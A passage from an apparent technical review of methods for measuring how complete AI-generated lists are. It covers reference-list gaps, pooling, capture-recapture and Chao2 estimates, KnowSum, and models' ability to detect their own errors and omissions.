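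Precision falls because three real lighthouses count as false entries. Recall rises because the reference list lacks a quarter of the county's lighthouses but only a sixth of those the system found. If c is the share of the answer set that is on the reference list, and s is the share of the system's correct entries that is on it, then

measured precision = true precision × s

measured recall = true recall × s / c

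In this example, c is 0.75 and s is 0.83. If the reference list has no false entries, its gaps can only lower measured precision. They raise measured recall when s is greater than c, which happens when the system tends to find the same members that the list includes. A system that found only the thirty obscure lighthouses would have an s of 0.67, and its measured recall would be 67% when its true recall was 75%.

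The table compares four lists of the county's lighthouses.

| List | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten famous ones | 100% | 25% | 0.40 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| The 24 names | 75% | 45% | 0.56 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.56 |
| The 30 on the reference list | 100% | 75% | 0.86 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All 40 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

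The two errors nearly cancel for the 24 names, so F1 barely changes, but the ranking reverses for the last two lists. The gaps favour systems that list only well-known names or read the same pages as the people who compiled the reference list, and penalise systems that search further.

When a reference list omits ten members, exact success is the score that suffers most, because a complete answer fails and an answer with the same ten omissions passes. DeepSearchQA would classify the complete answer as having all the members plus false entries. Some answers in that category may therefore be better than the reference lists.

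More lenient grading does not necessarily correct for gaps in the reference list. *CMASS* has a relaxed standard that accepts any part of the list, provided the answer adds nothing incorrect. If the list omitted some of 40 lighthouses, a system that named one famous lighthouse on the list would pass, but one that named all 40 would fail because the unlisted ones would count as incorrect.

An evaluator can reduce the effect of gaps in a reference list by separating entries that the evidence contradicts from entries it fails to confirm. *Beyond Questions* did this for 116,491 statements that its judge had not confirmed, and attributed the contradicted ones to model errors and the unsettled ones to limitations of the test. The judge accepted only 2.2% of the altered statements produced by swapping the values in 3,065 true ones. But treating every unsettled statement as a limitation of the test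 is too generous, because a model could invent a lighthouse and few documents would contradict it.

### Pooling the answers of several systems

When nobody can check every document, evaluators can use pooling. They merge the top results of several tested systems, have a person judge every document in the merged set, and count all other documents as irrelevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the use of pooling at TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. The TREC-8 collection from 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. Assessors judged 86,830 documents drawn from the top 100 results of 71 system runs, an average of about 0.3% of the collection per topic.

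Pooling also works for lists. In the earlier example, four agents each found 18 lighthouses, and their combined lists contained 33 real ones and 24 false entries. If a person checks all 57 names, the 33 real lighthouses become the reference list. Each agent's precision is then exact, but its recall appears as 18/33, or 55%, instead of 45%, because the reference list omits the seven lighthouses that all four agents missed. If a fifth agent finds one of those seven, the evaluator marks it as false, which lowers that agent's precision even though the answer is correct.

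Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this bias with 11 retrieval systems on four datasets. For each family of systems in turn, they marked as irrelevant any document that only that family had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems, 18 of them on two of the datasets and none on a third. Having a language model judge each new system's extra documents corrected all 19 reversals, almost by definition, because the study treated the full pool's ranking as correct. Pooling also needed 66% fewer judgments than grading each system separately, since the systems often returned the same documents.

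The model judge applied a broader standard of relevance than the human judges, which lowered measured recall by 17 to 39%. The change was similar for all systems, so their ranking stayed roughly the same. Recall figures are therefore much less dependable than rankings, but someone who wants to know how many lighthouses are missing needs the recall figure.

The bias can be small if the pool is large and varied. Voorhees and colleagues re-examined TREC-8 with two keyword systems and three neural retrieval systems, which work very differently from the systems of 1999. These systems and old runs that had not contributed to the pool returned 3,842 unjudged documents. Assessors found only 158 of them relevant, and the ranking of 134 runs hardly changed. The original pool benefited from 13 runs in which people had helped with the search. Those runs had found most of the relevant documents that only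 one participant found. Voorhees and colleagues warn that pooling can't remain reliable as collections grow unless budgets grow too.

The variety of systems used to build a pool matters because different kinds of systems find different documents. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) compares pools and reports that neural systems found more relevant passages than traditional ones at every depth. A pool built from traditional systems alone would have missed some of those passages.

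In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to search agents. Twenty of their 100 tasks ask for lists, such as animated films that meet conditions on ratings and running time. They compiled each reference list with programs that collected data from websites, then checked by hand every answer the tested agents gave and added the valid ones that were missing. They explain that without this step, correct answers could be counted as false and left out when recall is calculated.

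The additions make the scores fairer to the agents in the study. A later agent doesn't get the same benefit unless someone checks its answers too. A film that the programs and all the agents missed is still not on the list.

### Matching names and keeping lists current

Even a complete reference list is of little use if the grader can't match names to it. Gupta and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each name in an answer means the same as any name on the reference list. *CMASS* also gives its judge known aliases and clarifying details. Aliases probably help most with obscure entities, since a judge may fail to match "Isle Royale light" with "Menagerie Island light", two names for the same lighthouse.

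The treatment of duplicates affects the score. Suppose the list of 24 names also repeats three of its 18 correct lighthouses under other names:

| Treatment of the three repeats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with the originals | 75% | 45% |
| Counted as false entries | 67% | 45% |
| Counted as extra correct entries | 78% | 52.5% |

Merging gives the right score for finding lighthouses, although a reader may still find the repeats annoying. *CMASS* merges them.

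Matching answers to a reference list can be too strict or too loose. Jeong found that a simple comparison treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as different values. It marked correct answers wrong and, because it was also used in building the reference tables, removed sound columns from them. Jeong's replacement ignores such differences in format and accepts names that overlap enough. In a list of lighthouses, accepting overlapping names could mistake one of Copper Harbor's two rear range lights for the other.

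Wong and colleagues compared four model judges with human experts on 200 answers, and agreement ranged from 97.8 to 98.3%. Some of this agreement arose because the researchers had already revised questions and reference tables for which automatic scores differed too much from human ones. The experts also graded against the reference tables, so the agreement doesn't show whether those tables were complete.

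Even a small error rate in judging matters when only a perfect list counts as a success. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct names, independently of one another, a perfect list of 40 lighthouses would receive a perfect score only about 45% of the time.

Reference lists also go out of date. Correctly including a new lighthouse then counts as a false entry, and correctly leaving out a demolished one counts as an omission. Even if the question specifies a date, websites can change or disappear, so Gupta and colleagues expect their questions to need periodic review.

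### Measuring completeness in longer texts

Some answers are prose instead of lists, and an evaluator may want to know which facts are missing as well as which names. An earlier metric divides the number of supported facts in an answer by a preset number, which doesn't identify the missing ones. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compare the answer with a set of background texts:

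score = statements covered / (statements covered + statements missing)

The statements come from the background texts, and a filter first removes those that are irrelevant to the question. The researchers tested three ways of sorting them into covered and missing:

- **Comparing statements:** a model splits the answer and the texts into single statements and checks, pair by pair, whether one implies another. An answer with 20 statements and texts with 100 would require 13,900 checks.
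- **Comparing answers to questions:** a model writes questions about the content, answers them separately from the texts and from the response, and compares the results.
- **Asking directly:** a model receives everything at once and states what the response covers and what it lacks.

In a hand check of 50 examples, the output was fully correct for 48% with the first method, 66% with the second and 88% with the third. The third method was the simplest and most accurate, but its accuracy depended more on the model used than the second method's did.

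The score also depends on how finely a method divides the facts, so scores from different methods are not comparable. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, answers by GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.71 with the second method and 0.83 with the third.

Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't be better than the background texts. If three web pages together name 30 of the county's 40 lighthouses, an answer that names those 30 can score 1. Adding one of the other ten would not change the score. But if one of the pages includes a lighthouse that doesn't exist, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

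## Estimating how many entries are missing when no reference list exists

If nobody has a full list of a county's lighthouses, the overlap between two attempts to list them gives some evidence of how many are missing. The larger the share of names that appear on both lists, the fewer lighthouses are likely to be missing from both. Pooling merges such lists into a reference list, but the methods below use the overlap to estimate how many members all the lists missed. These methods are most accurate when every member is about equally easy to find, which is rarely true of sets with many obscure members.

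### What the overlap between two lists suggests

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and check how many in a second catch carry a mark. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, describes capture-recapture as combining partial samples of a single closed population, meaning one whose membership doesn't change.

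Suppose one list has a correct entries, a second has b, and they share m. If the second list is a fair sample of the set, the first list's share of it, m/b, is also roughly the first list's share of the whole set. This gives

estimated total = ab/m

In the earlier example, a model had a 0.9 chance of listing each of ten famous lighthouses and a 0.3 chance of listing each of thirty obscure ones. The table shows the expected results of two independent runs.

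| Lighthouses | Correct entries in each run | Shared by both runs | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure | 9 | 2.7 | 30 | 30 |
| All together | 18 | 10.8 | 30 | 40 |

The overlap suggests a total of 30, so each run appears to have found 60% of the lighthouses when it actually found 45%. Unequal popularity causes this error by increasing the overlap. The famous lighthouses are a quarter of the set but three quarters of the names the two lists share. If every lighthouse had a 0.45 chance of being listed, the runs would share 8.1 names and the formula would give the correct total of 40. An evaluator who can sort the names by popularity can instead estimate each group separately and add the results, as the first two rows show. This works only if the lighthouses within each group are about equally likely to be listed.

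No such correction can reveal members that neither run could find. If the county had another 20 lighthouses that the model never learned about, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one run covers mainly the north shore and the other mainly the south, they might share only two of their 18 names, and the estimate would be 162. False entries also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If each list had six false names and none of these appeared on both, the estimate would be 24 × 24 / 10.8, or 53. If software missed two matches because the lists used different names for the same lighthouses, the estimate from the correct entries alone would rise from 30 to 37. These errors can offset the effect of unequal popularity, so an estimate may be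 close to the truth by accident.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured how false matches affect the estimate when the true total is known. They studied the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose code fills thousands of files, and counted the places where one file uses something defined in another. Their first list was a complete index and their second came from a text search. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, regardless of that list's recall. A search with 81.8% precision and 16% recall therefore gave an estimate 1.22 times the true total, and a better search with 87.4% precision and 45% recall gave an estimate 1.14 times the true total.

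### Singletons and the Chao2 estimate

With more than two runs, an evaluator can count how many runs listed each name. Names that only one run listed, called singletons, are the best sign that others remain. Good-Turing estimation divides the number of singletons by the number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be a new name (Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). The same method underlies the bound on false statements by calibrated models.

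For lists, dividing the number of singletons by the number of runs estimates how many new names the next run will add. Five runs of the lighthouse example would produce about 10.8 singletons, which gives a prediction of 2.2 new names, compared with a true expectation of 1.5. The prediction is somewhat high because it actually estimates what the fifth run added, and each run adds fewer names than the one before.

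The Chao2 formula estimates the whole set. If n runs together found S members, of which Q₁ appeared in exactly one run and Q₂ in exactly two, then

estimated total = S + (n − 1)/n × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Chao2 is a lower bound for the following reason. Suppose each member has its own chance p of appearing in a run, and runs are independent. The expected counts are sums over all members:

- never found: Σ(1 − p)ⁿ
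- found once: Q₁ = n × Σp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹
- found twice: Q₂ = n(n − 1)/2 × Σp²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in the second line is at most the product of the sums in the other two. Rearranging, the expected number never found is at least (n − 1)/n × Q₁²/(2Q₂), with equality only if every member has the same p. The expected number can be higher than this because members that rarely appear add little to the estimate. For example, a lighthouse with a one in a thousand chance of appearing is almost certainly missing, but it will hardly ever be a singleton, so it adds almost nothing.

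The next table applies Chao2 to expected counts in two cases. In the first, each obscure lighthouse has a 0.3 chance of being listed in each run. In the second, half of them have a 0.5 chance and half have a 0.1 chance, so the average is still 0.3.

| Runs | Found, equal chances | Chao2, equal chances | Found, unequal chances | Chao2, unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 |
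| 5 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 39.2 |

With two runs, Chao2 gives the same answer as ab/m. By the fifth run it does much better in the first case, because nearly every famous lighthouse has appeared at least three times and no longer affects the formula. In the second case its estimate is still almost six too low. Adding the 20 lighthouses that the model never learned about would not change the table.

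The second case also shows that a list can be missing many names even when the chance of seeing a new one is low. After five runs, the lists contain 90 correct entries in total, about 7 of them singletons, so only about 8% of the entries in the next list should be new, even though 23% of the lighthouses are still missing.

Some researchers choose Chao estimates because they tend to be too low rather than too high. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses one to help decide how much further to extend a catalogue of chants without exaggerating the value of more cataloguing. But for someone checking whether a list is complete, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because it can hide missing entries. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) also warns that a small sample may contain no singletons by chance, which makes it look complete.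 The same thing happens if a developer turns off the randomness in a model's output. Every run then lists the same 18 lighthouses, so there are no singletons and the estimated total is 18.

### Earlier tests on crowds and Wikidata

Researchers tried these estimates on human answers long before they tried them on language models. In *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012), Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues paid online workers one cent for each item they named from a set. For the 50 US states, the estimates were stable and close to 50 after 150 answers, although it took 225 answers on average to collect every state. For the 192 members of the United Nations, a formula based on every country being equally likely to be named gave estimates well below 192, while two of Chao's formulas were about right on average.

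In some of the UN runs, the estimates rose far above 192 before coming back down. A few workers who gave many answers each caused the overestimates. A worker seldom names the same country twice, so one busy worker adds many singletons, which raise the formula's estimate of how many countries are unseen. With only one worker, every answer is a singleton and the estimate is infinite. Limiting how many singletons the busiest workers could contribute removed most of the excess.

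A language model's list also normally names each lighthouse only once. Chao2 avoids this problem by treating the whole list as one observation. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) similarly argues that it is more plausible to treat days of collecting butterflies as independent than individual butterflies, because species that share a habitat turn up together.

The estimate for ice cream flavours never settled. The flavours varied widely in popularity, and new ones kept arriving. Trushkowsky and colleagues concluded that predicting a total makes little sense for such a set, and quoted the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 remark that one can usually give only a lower bound. They proposed estimating how many new items the next batch of answers would add, so that users could decide whether to pay for it. After 150 answers about US states, the method predicted 3.4 new states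 from another 100, and the workers supplied 3.5. After 1,000 answers about ice cream, it predicted 35 new flavours from another 200, but 55 arrived.

Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, used volunteers' edits to Wikidata in the same way. An entity counted as seen in a month if at least one edit that month involved it. They compared the estimates with published totals for eight classes, with mixed results. Wikidata had 6,256 of the 6,258 municipalities of the Czech Republic, and the estimates converged on the right number. It had 4,222 of 4,669 skyscrapers, and the estimates were too high because so many of them were singletons, meaning they had been seen only once. Bulk imports caused temporary overestimates for Van Gogh's paintings.

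Luggen and colleagues also proposed a way to recognise complete classes without a published total. Over recent months, they averaged the gap between the estimated class size and the number of entities already in Wikidata, as a percentage of the number in Wikidata. Complete classes had gaps below 0.1%, while most incomplete ones had gaps of several percent or more, such as 19% for waterfalls. The method can fail, however, as it did for Mexican cathedrals. Wikidata had 63 of the 93 on a published list, but two of the estimators gave a gap of only 1.6%, or about one missing cathedral instead of 30. Editors had evidently returned often to the cathedrals already in Wikidata, and their edits contained no evidence of the 30 missing ones.

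### KnowSum and predictions far beyond the sample

Predicting what many more runs would find is harder. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later devised a rule for predicting how many new species another two years would bring, which is described in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016). The rule alternately adds and subtracts the counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, for a prediction of 75 new species.

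If the new effort is t times the old, the rule multiplies the first count by t, the second by t², the third by t³ and so on. It works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the growing multipliers make the result very unstable, so later versions give the higher counts less weight.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used one of these smoothed versions in KnowSum, a method for estimating how much a language model knows but has not yet listed. It has five steps:

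1. Ask the model for a list many times. The researchers asked for 20 mathematical theorems 30,000 times and for 50 human diseases 3,000 times.
2. Discard names that outside sources do not confirm. They used Wikipedia and two mathematical sites for theorems, and a standard database for diseases.
3. Merge different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
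5. Predict how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers, and add these to the items already found.

| Model | Theorems found | Estimated total | Share found | Diseases found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
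| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues' main finding is that models typically express only 20 to 50% of what they are estimated to know. Their figures for theorems and diseases don't fit this range well. Seven of the nine theorem shares in the table are above 50%. They also reported results for a broader group of mathematical concepts and a narrower group of diseases, and across all four groups, 21 of 36 shares round to more than 50%. Lower shares come mostly from their other experiments, on biomedical search and open-ended writing.

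The estimated totals are also doubtful because some contradict each other. Mistral's is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 for all diseases, which include them. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have higher totals for theorems alone than for the broader group that contains them. For Qwen2.5, the estimated number of entries not yet listed is 95 for diseases of body parts but zero for all diseases.

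The hundredfold prediction probably explains much of this. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that no method can reliably predict further than about log n times the original sample for every possible pattern of popularity, where n is the sample size. The natural logarithm is 13 for the 600,000 theorem names that Li and colleagues requested and 12 for the 150,000 disease names. The limit is only an order of magnitude, but 100 is about eight times as large. The guarantee also weakens as t, the multiple of the original sample being predicted, grows, because the bound on the squared error shrinks only as n^(−1/t). For 600,000 names this factor is about 0.01 at t = 3 but 0.88 at t = 100, so even a sample this large barely reduces the bound for a hundredfold prediction.

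The proof concerns the worst case, so KnowSum's estimate could still be right if the popularity of theorems follows a favourable pattern. Eriksson notes that predictions this far ahead need an extra assumption, such as a power law for how quickly items become rarer. Li and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched held-back answers, but they tested only up to t = 3.

They also observed that their estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula would cause this whether or not a model was running out of theorems, because its multipliers approach fixed values as t grows. With the setting that worked best for most models, the multipliers at t = 100 are about −65 for items seen four times and +52 for items seen five times. If one theorem appeared four times instead of five, the estimated total would fall by about 117.

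Even an accurate prediction would cover only what the same prompt would eventually produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201 theorems, less than a sixth of the estimate for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Claude probably kept repeating the same well-known ones. Clearer instructions and longer lists also raised the estimated totals. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a Chao estimate to language models, states that the result covers what one sampling process has not yet drawn, not what no process could find.

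### When repeated runs stop finding new names

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides data for testing whether a list is complete when asking a model the same question ten times produces few new names by the end. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells audits of how often AI systems mention brands, but mostly argues for caution about such audits in the study's conclusions.

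In September 2026, six systems each answered 50 buying questions 15 times, giving 4,500 responses. One question was "What is the best CRM for small businesses?" (a CRM is a program for managing customers). Żatuchin extracted the names of organizations from the responses and calculated, for each question, what share of the names found across all 15 runs would appear in ten of those runs chosen at random. The table gives medians over the 50 questions, except in the singletons column.

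| System | Organizations found in 15 runs | Questions with singletons, of 50 | Share found in ten runs | Share after names were extracted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 45 | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.5 | 45 | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 46 | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19 | 43 | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 46 | 94.3% | 89.5% |
| Sonar, with web search | 8 | 32 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

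Ten runs found most of the organizations that fifteen did, but this doesn't measure how complete the list is, because the fifteen runs may have missed some too. In the lighthouse example with equal chances, ten runs would find 98% of what fifteen find. That would still be true if the county had 20 more lighthouses the model had never learned about, but ten runs would then find only 65% of the true total.

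The last run is an equally poor guide to how many entries are missing. For each of the five systems without search, it added no new organization on 39 to 41 of the 50 questions. Most of those questions still had organizations named in only one run, so further runs would probably have found more. A system can also stop producing new names while other systems supply names it never gave. For a typical question, the six systems together named 38.5 organizations, and the one that named the most covered 83% of them.

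Chao2 did not reliably detect missing entries. For Sonar, the median ratio of organizations found to the Chao2 estimate was 1.00, which suggests complete lists, but 32 questions had singletons (organizations that appeared in only one run). Twelve of these questions had exactly one singleton (Q₁ = 1) and no organization that appeared in exactly two runs. The standard formula would then divide by zero. The usual substitute, Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2, is zero, so the estimate equals the number of organizations found.

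The figures also depended on how software extracted the names. The original program had discarded most one-word names that occurred only once, which removed clutter but also removed the singletons that any estimate of missing names depends on. One was GoHighLevel, which a GPT model had given in answer to the CRM question. When Żatuchin had a model reconsider all 45,683 candidate names, the set of organizations changed in half of the responses. The number found by Mistral Large rose from 31 to 40.5, and the share that ten runs had found fell by almost five points. A language model did the extraction both times, and no person checked a sample.

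A user can decide when to stop without estimating the total. Eriksson distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?", and the second is far easier to answer over a short period. A user could stop once the expected number of new names per run, estimated from the singletons, falls below one half. In the lighthouse example with unequal chances, this would happen after 12 runs, with about four lighthouses still missing. The rule is a sensible way to limit spending, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list.

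In other settings, the goal is a particular level of recall. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) explains that most stopping methods for document review work this way, partly because parties in legal cases must reach an agreed or required recall when they search for relevant documents. Such a method is only as good as its estimate of recall. The same paper proposes stopping instead when the evidence is sufficient for the decision that depends on it. This approach suits a tourist planning a route better than a historian who wants a complete list of lighthouses.

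### Giving recall as a range

If overlap gives only a lower bound on the number missing, a report should give recall as a range. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) derives such ranges for systems in which several AI agents select items and a human expert judges only what they select.

In an invented example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and experts accept 120 of the 200. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could also be acceptable, so recall lies between 13% and 100%. High precision or agreement among the reviewers would not narrow this range much. Reviewers built on similar models may agree because they miss the same papers.

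Records of who selected each paper can lower the top of the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each of the three reviewers alone selected 30, each pair selected 6 that the third did not, and all three selected 12. Among the papers the third reviewer did not select, the first two selected 30 each alone and 6 together. By capture-recapture, all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Recall is then at most 120/270, or 44%, and the range becomes 13 to 44%.

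This upper limit assumes that a paper selected by one reviewer is at least as likely as others to be selected by another. The assumption would fail if reviewers specialized in different subjects or agents searched different shores. It still holds when some lighthouses are more popular than others, because that makes the agents' choices more alike. The estimate of 30 lighthouses from two runs is therefore a valid minimum, though too low as an estimate of the total. The two runs together found 25.2 lighthouses, so their combined recall is at most 84%, and it is actually 63%. The lower limit on recall is close to zero, because an open set has no equivalent of the 800 unselected papers to limit how many entries are missing.

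### Checks that use outside information

To raise the lower end of the range, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the lists. One option is to plant known members and see how many the system finds. Software engineers have tested estimates of undiscovered errors this way. Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before inspectors read them, so that the estimates could be compared with the true number.

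An evaluator can estimate the recall of a system's list of lighthouses in a county by checking it against some known lighthouses withheld from the system. If an old chart shows 20 obscure lighthouses in the county and the list includes 8 of them, this suggests a recall of 40% for obscure lighthouses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 64%. The check measures recall only for lighthouses like the known ones, so using famous lighthouses would make the list look far more complete. Even obscure lighthouses that appear on a chart may be easier to find than those that don't. However, even one known lighthouse missing from the list shows that the list is incomplete.

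Another option is to examine a random sample of what the system rejected, which is called an elusion test in legal document review. Chang and Zhang show that this test can estimate the number of missed items to any desired accuracy without assuming anything about the agents. In their example, judging 192 of the 800 unselected papers would give the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the estimate were 150, recall would be between 38% and 55%.

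Evaluators need larger samples when relevant items are rare. Suppose a system reads 5,000 web pages, correctly keeps 60 that describe lighthouses in the county and rejects the other 4,940. If an evaluator checks 300 of the rejected pages and finds no lighthouses, as many as 1% of the rejected pages could still describe one, at 95% confidence. With those 49 pages missing, recall would be only 55%. Because the evaluator checks only pages the system collected, this test can detect a filter that discards obscure lighthouses but not a search that never reached their pages.

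A published total is the simplest check, and it gives a list's recall no matter how hard the missing members are to find. But the source and the list must count the same things, and published totals can differ widely, as they do for Michigan's lighthouses. Luggen and colleagues used a published figure of 1,000,809 for the world's mountains, but acknowledged that it was only suggestive. Wikidata had 444,222, and nobody can say how much of the gap comes from missing mountains and how much from different definitions of a mountain.

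## Whether a system can tell that its own list is wrong or incomplete

If a system could report the errors in its own list, readers would not have to repeat the search or check whether known members are missing. The system would have to judge both whether each entry is correct and whether the list is complete. It may be good at the first task and still bad at the second, because it has a name to check for each entry but not for an omission. Suppose a region has 40 lighthouses and a system lists 24 names, 18 of them correct. If the system then checks every name perfectly and removes the six false ones, precision rises from 75% to 100%, but recall stays at 45%.

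### Checking entries one at a time

A model that puts a false entry on a list can often answer a direct question about it correctly. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give an example in which ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. In their method, the model drafts a list, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then revises the list. The method works better if the model can't see the draft while answering, because otherwise the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

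The method was tested on Llama 65B, an older open model, without search. One set of questions asked for people in a given profession born in a given city. A harder set asked for members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films.

| Questions | Method | Precision | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
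| Birthplaces | Draft, then checking | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia categories | Draft only | 0.12 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Wikipedia categories | Draft, then checking | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

Checking doubled the precision of the lists on the birthplace questions by removing about three quarters of the wrong names, but it also removed a third of the correct ones. Each question had roughly 600 known answers, so recall fell from about 0.1% to 0.06%.

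Open questions worked better than yes/no questions for checking a list, because a model's answers tend to follow whatever the question suggests. For example, "Which county is this lighthouse in?" is a better check than "Is this lighthouse in the county?"

Checking raised recall from 0.38 to 0.46 on questions such as who invented the printing press and in what year. It is clear from the wording of these questions which parts the answer needs, so a check can replace a wrong part with the right one. If the question is about all the lighthouses in a county, a system can't tell from the wording how many names to expect.

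### Signals inside the model

Another approach looks for signs of invention in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from these activations whether each word fragment belongs to an invented name, date or citation. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of model answers.

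On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of real entities, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

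If all six false entries in the list of 24 were invented, a probe with these rates would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about two of the 18 real lighthouses. Removing the flagged names would raise precision from 75% to about 91% and lower recall from 45% to about 41%.

The probe would do less well if some false entries were real lighthouses in the next county. Obeso and colleagues warn that many errors wrongly connect real entities, which leaves no invented name to detect. The researchers also labeled an entity as invented if the search found too little information to decide, so a real lighthouse with almost no web presence could be mislabeled.

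Huang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increases confident errors, and that for 68% of these errors, repeated sampling produced the same false entity. Semantic entropy, which detects errors by how much sampled answers differ in meaning, therefore stopped working, with an AUC of 0.51 on post-trained models compared with 0.78 on raw ones. Five remedies applied at answer time, including asking the model to correct itself, removed at most about 8% of the confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

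These were single-answer questions put to small models. If lists behave the same way, a false lighthouse could appear in run after run and so look reliable. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked on post-trained models, so activations may contain signs of error that repeated answers do not, but they did not test the probes separately on confident errors.

### Noticing that something is missing

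The simplest test of whether a model notices an omission gives it both the complete and the incomplete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used 4,302 documents, made up of poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Models saw each document alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to name the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, had an average F1 of 71.2%, with 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes.

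Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models scored about 99% on lines inserted into poems and at least 86% on lines inserted into code. When lines were missing, Claude scored 73.5% on poems and 35.7% on code. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may have more trouble noticing omissions from nearly complete lists.

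In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These three found nearly all the lines added to code, but their scores for finding removed lines were still "far from ceiling."

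A test with images suggests that the weakness persists in more recent models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on images from which an essential part of an object had been removed. On average, the models recognised in only 50.6% of cases that the part was not visible. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 46.9%, although it was right about 99.8% of the unedited images.

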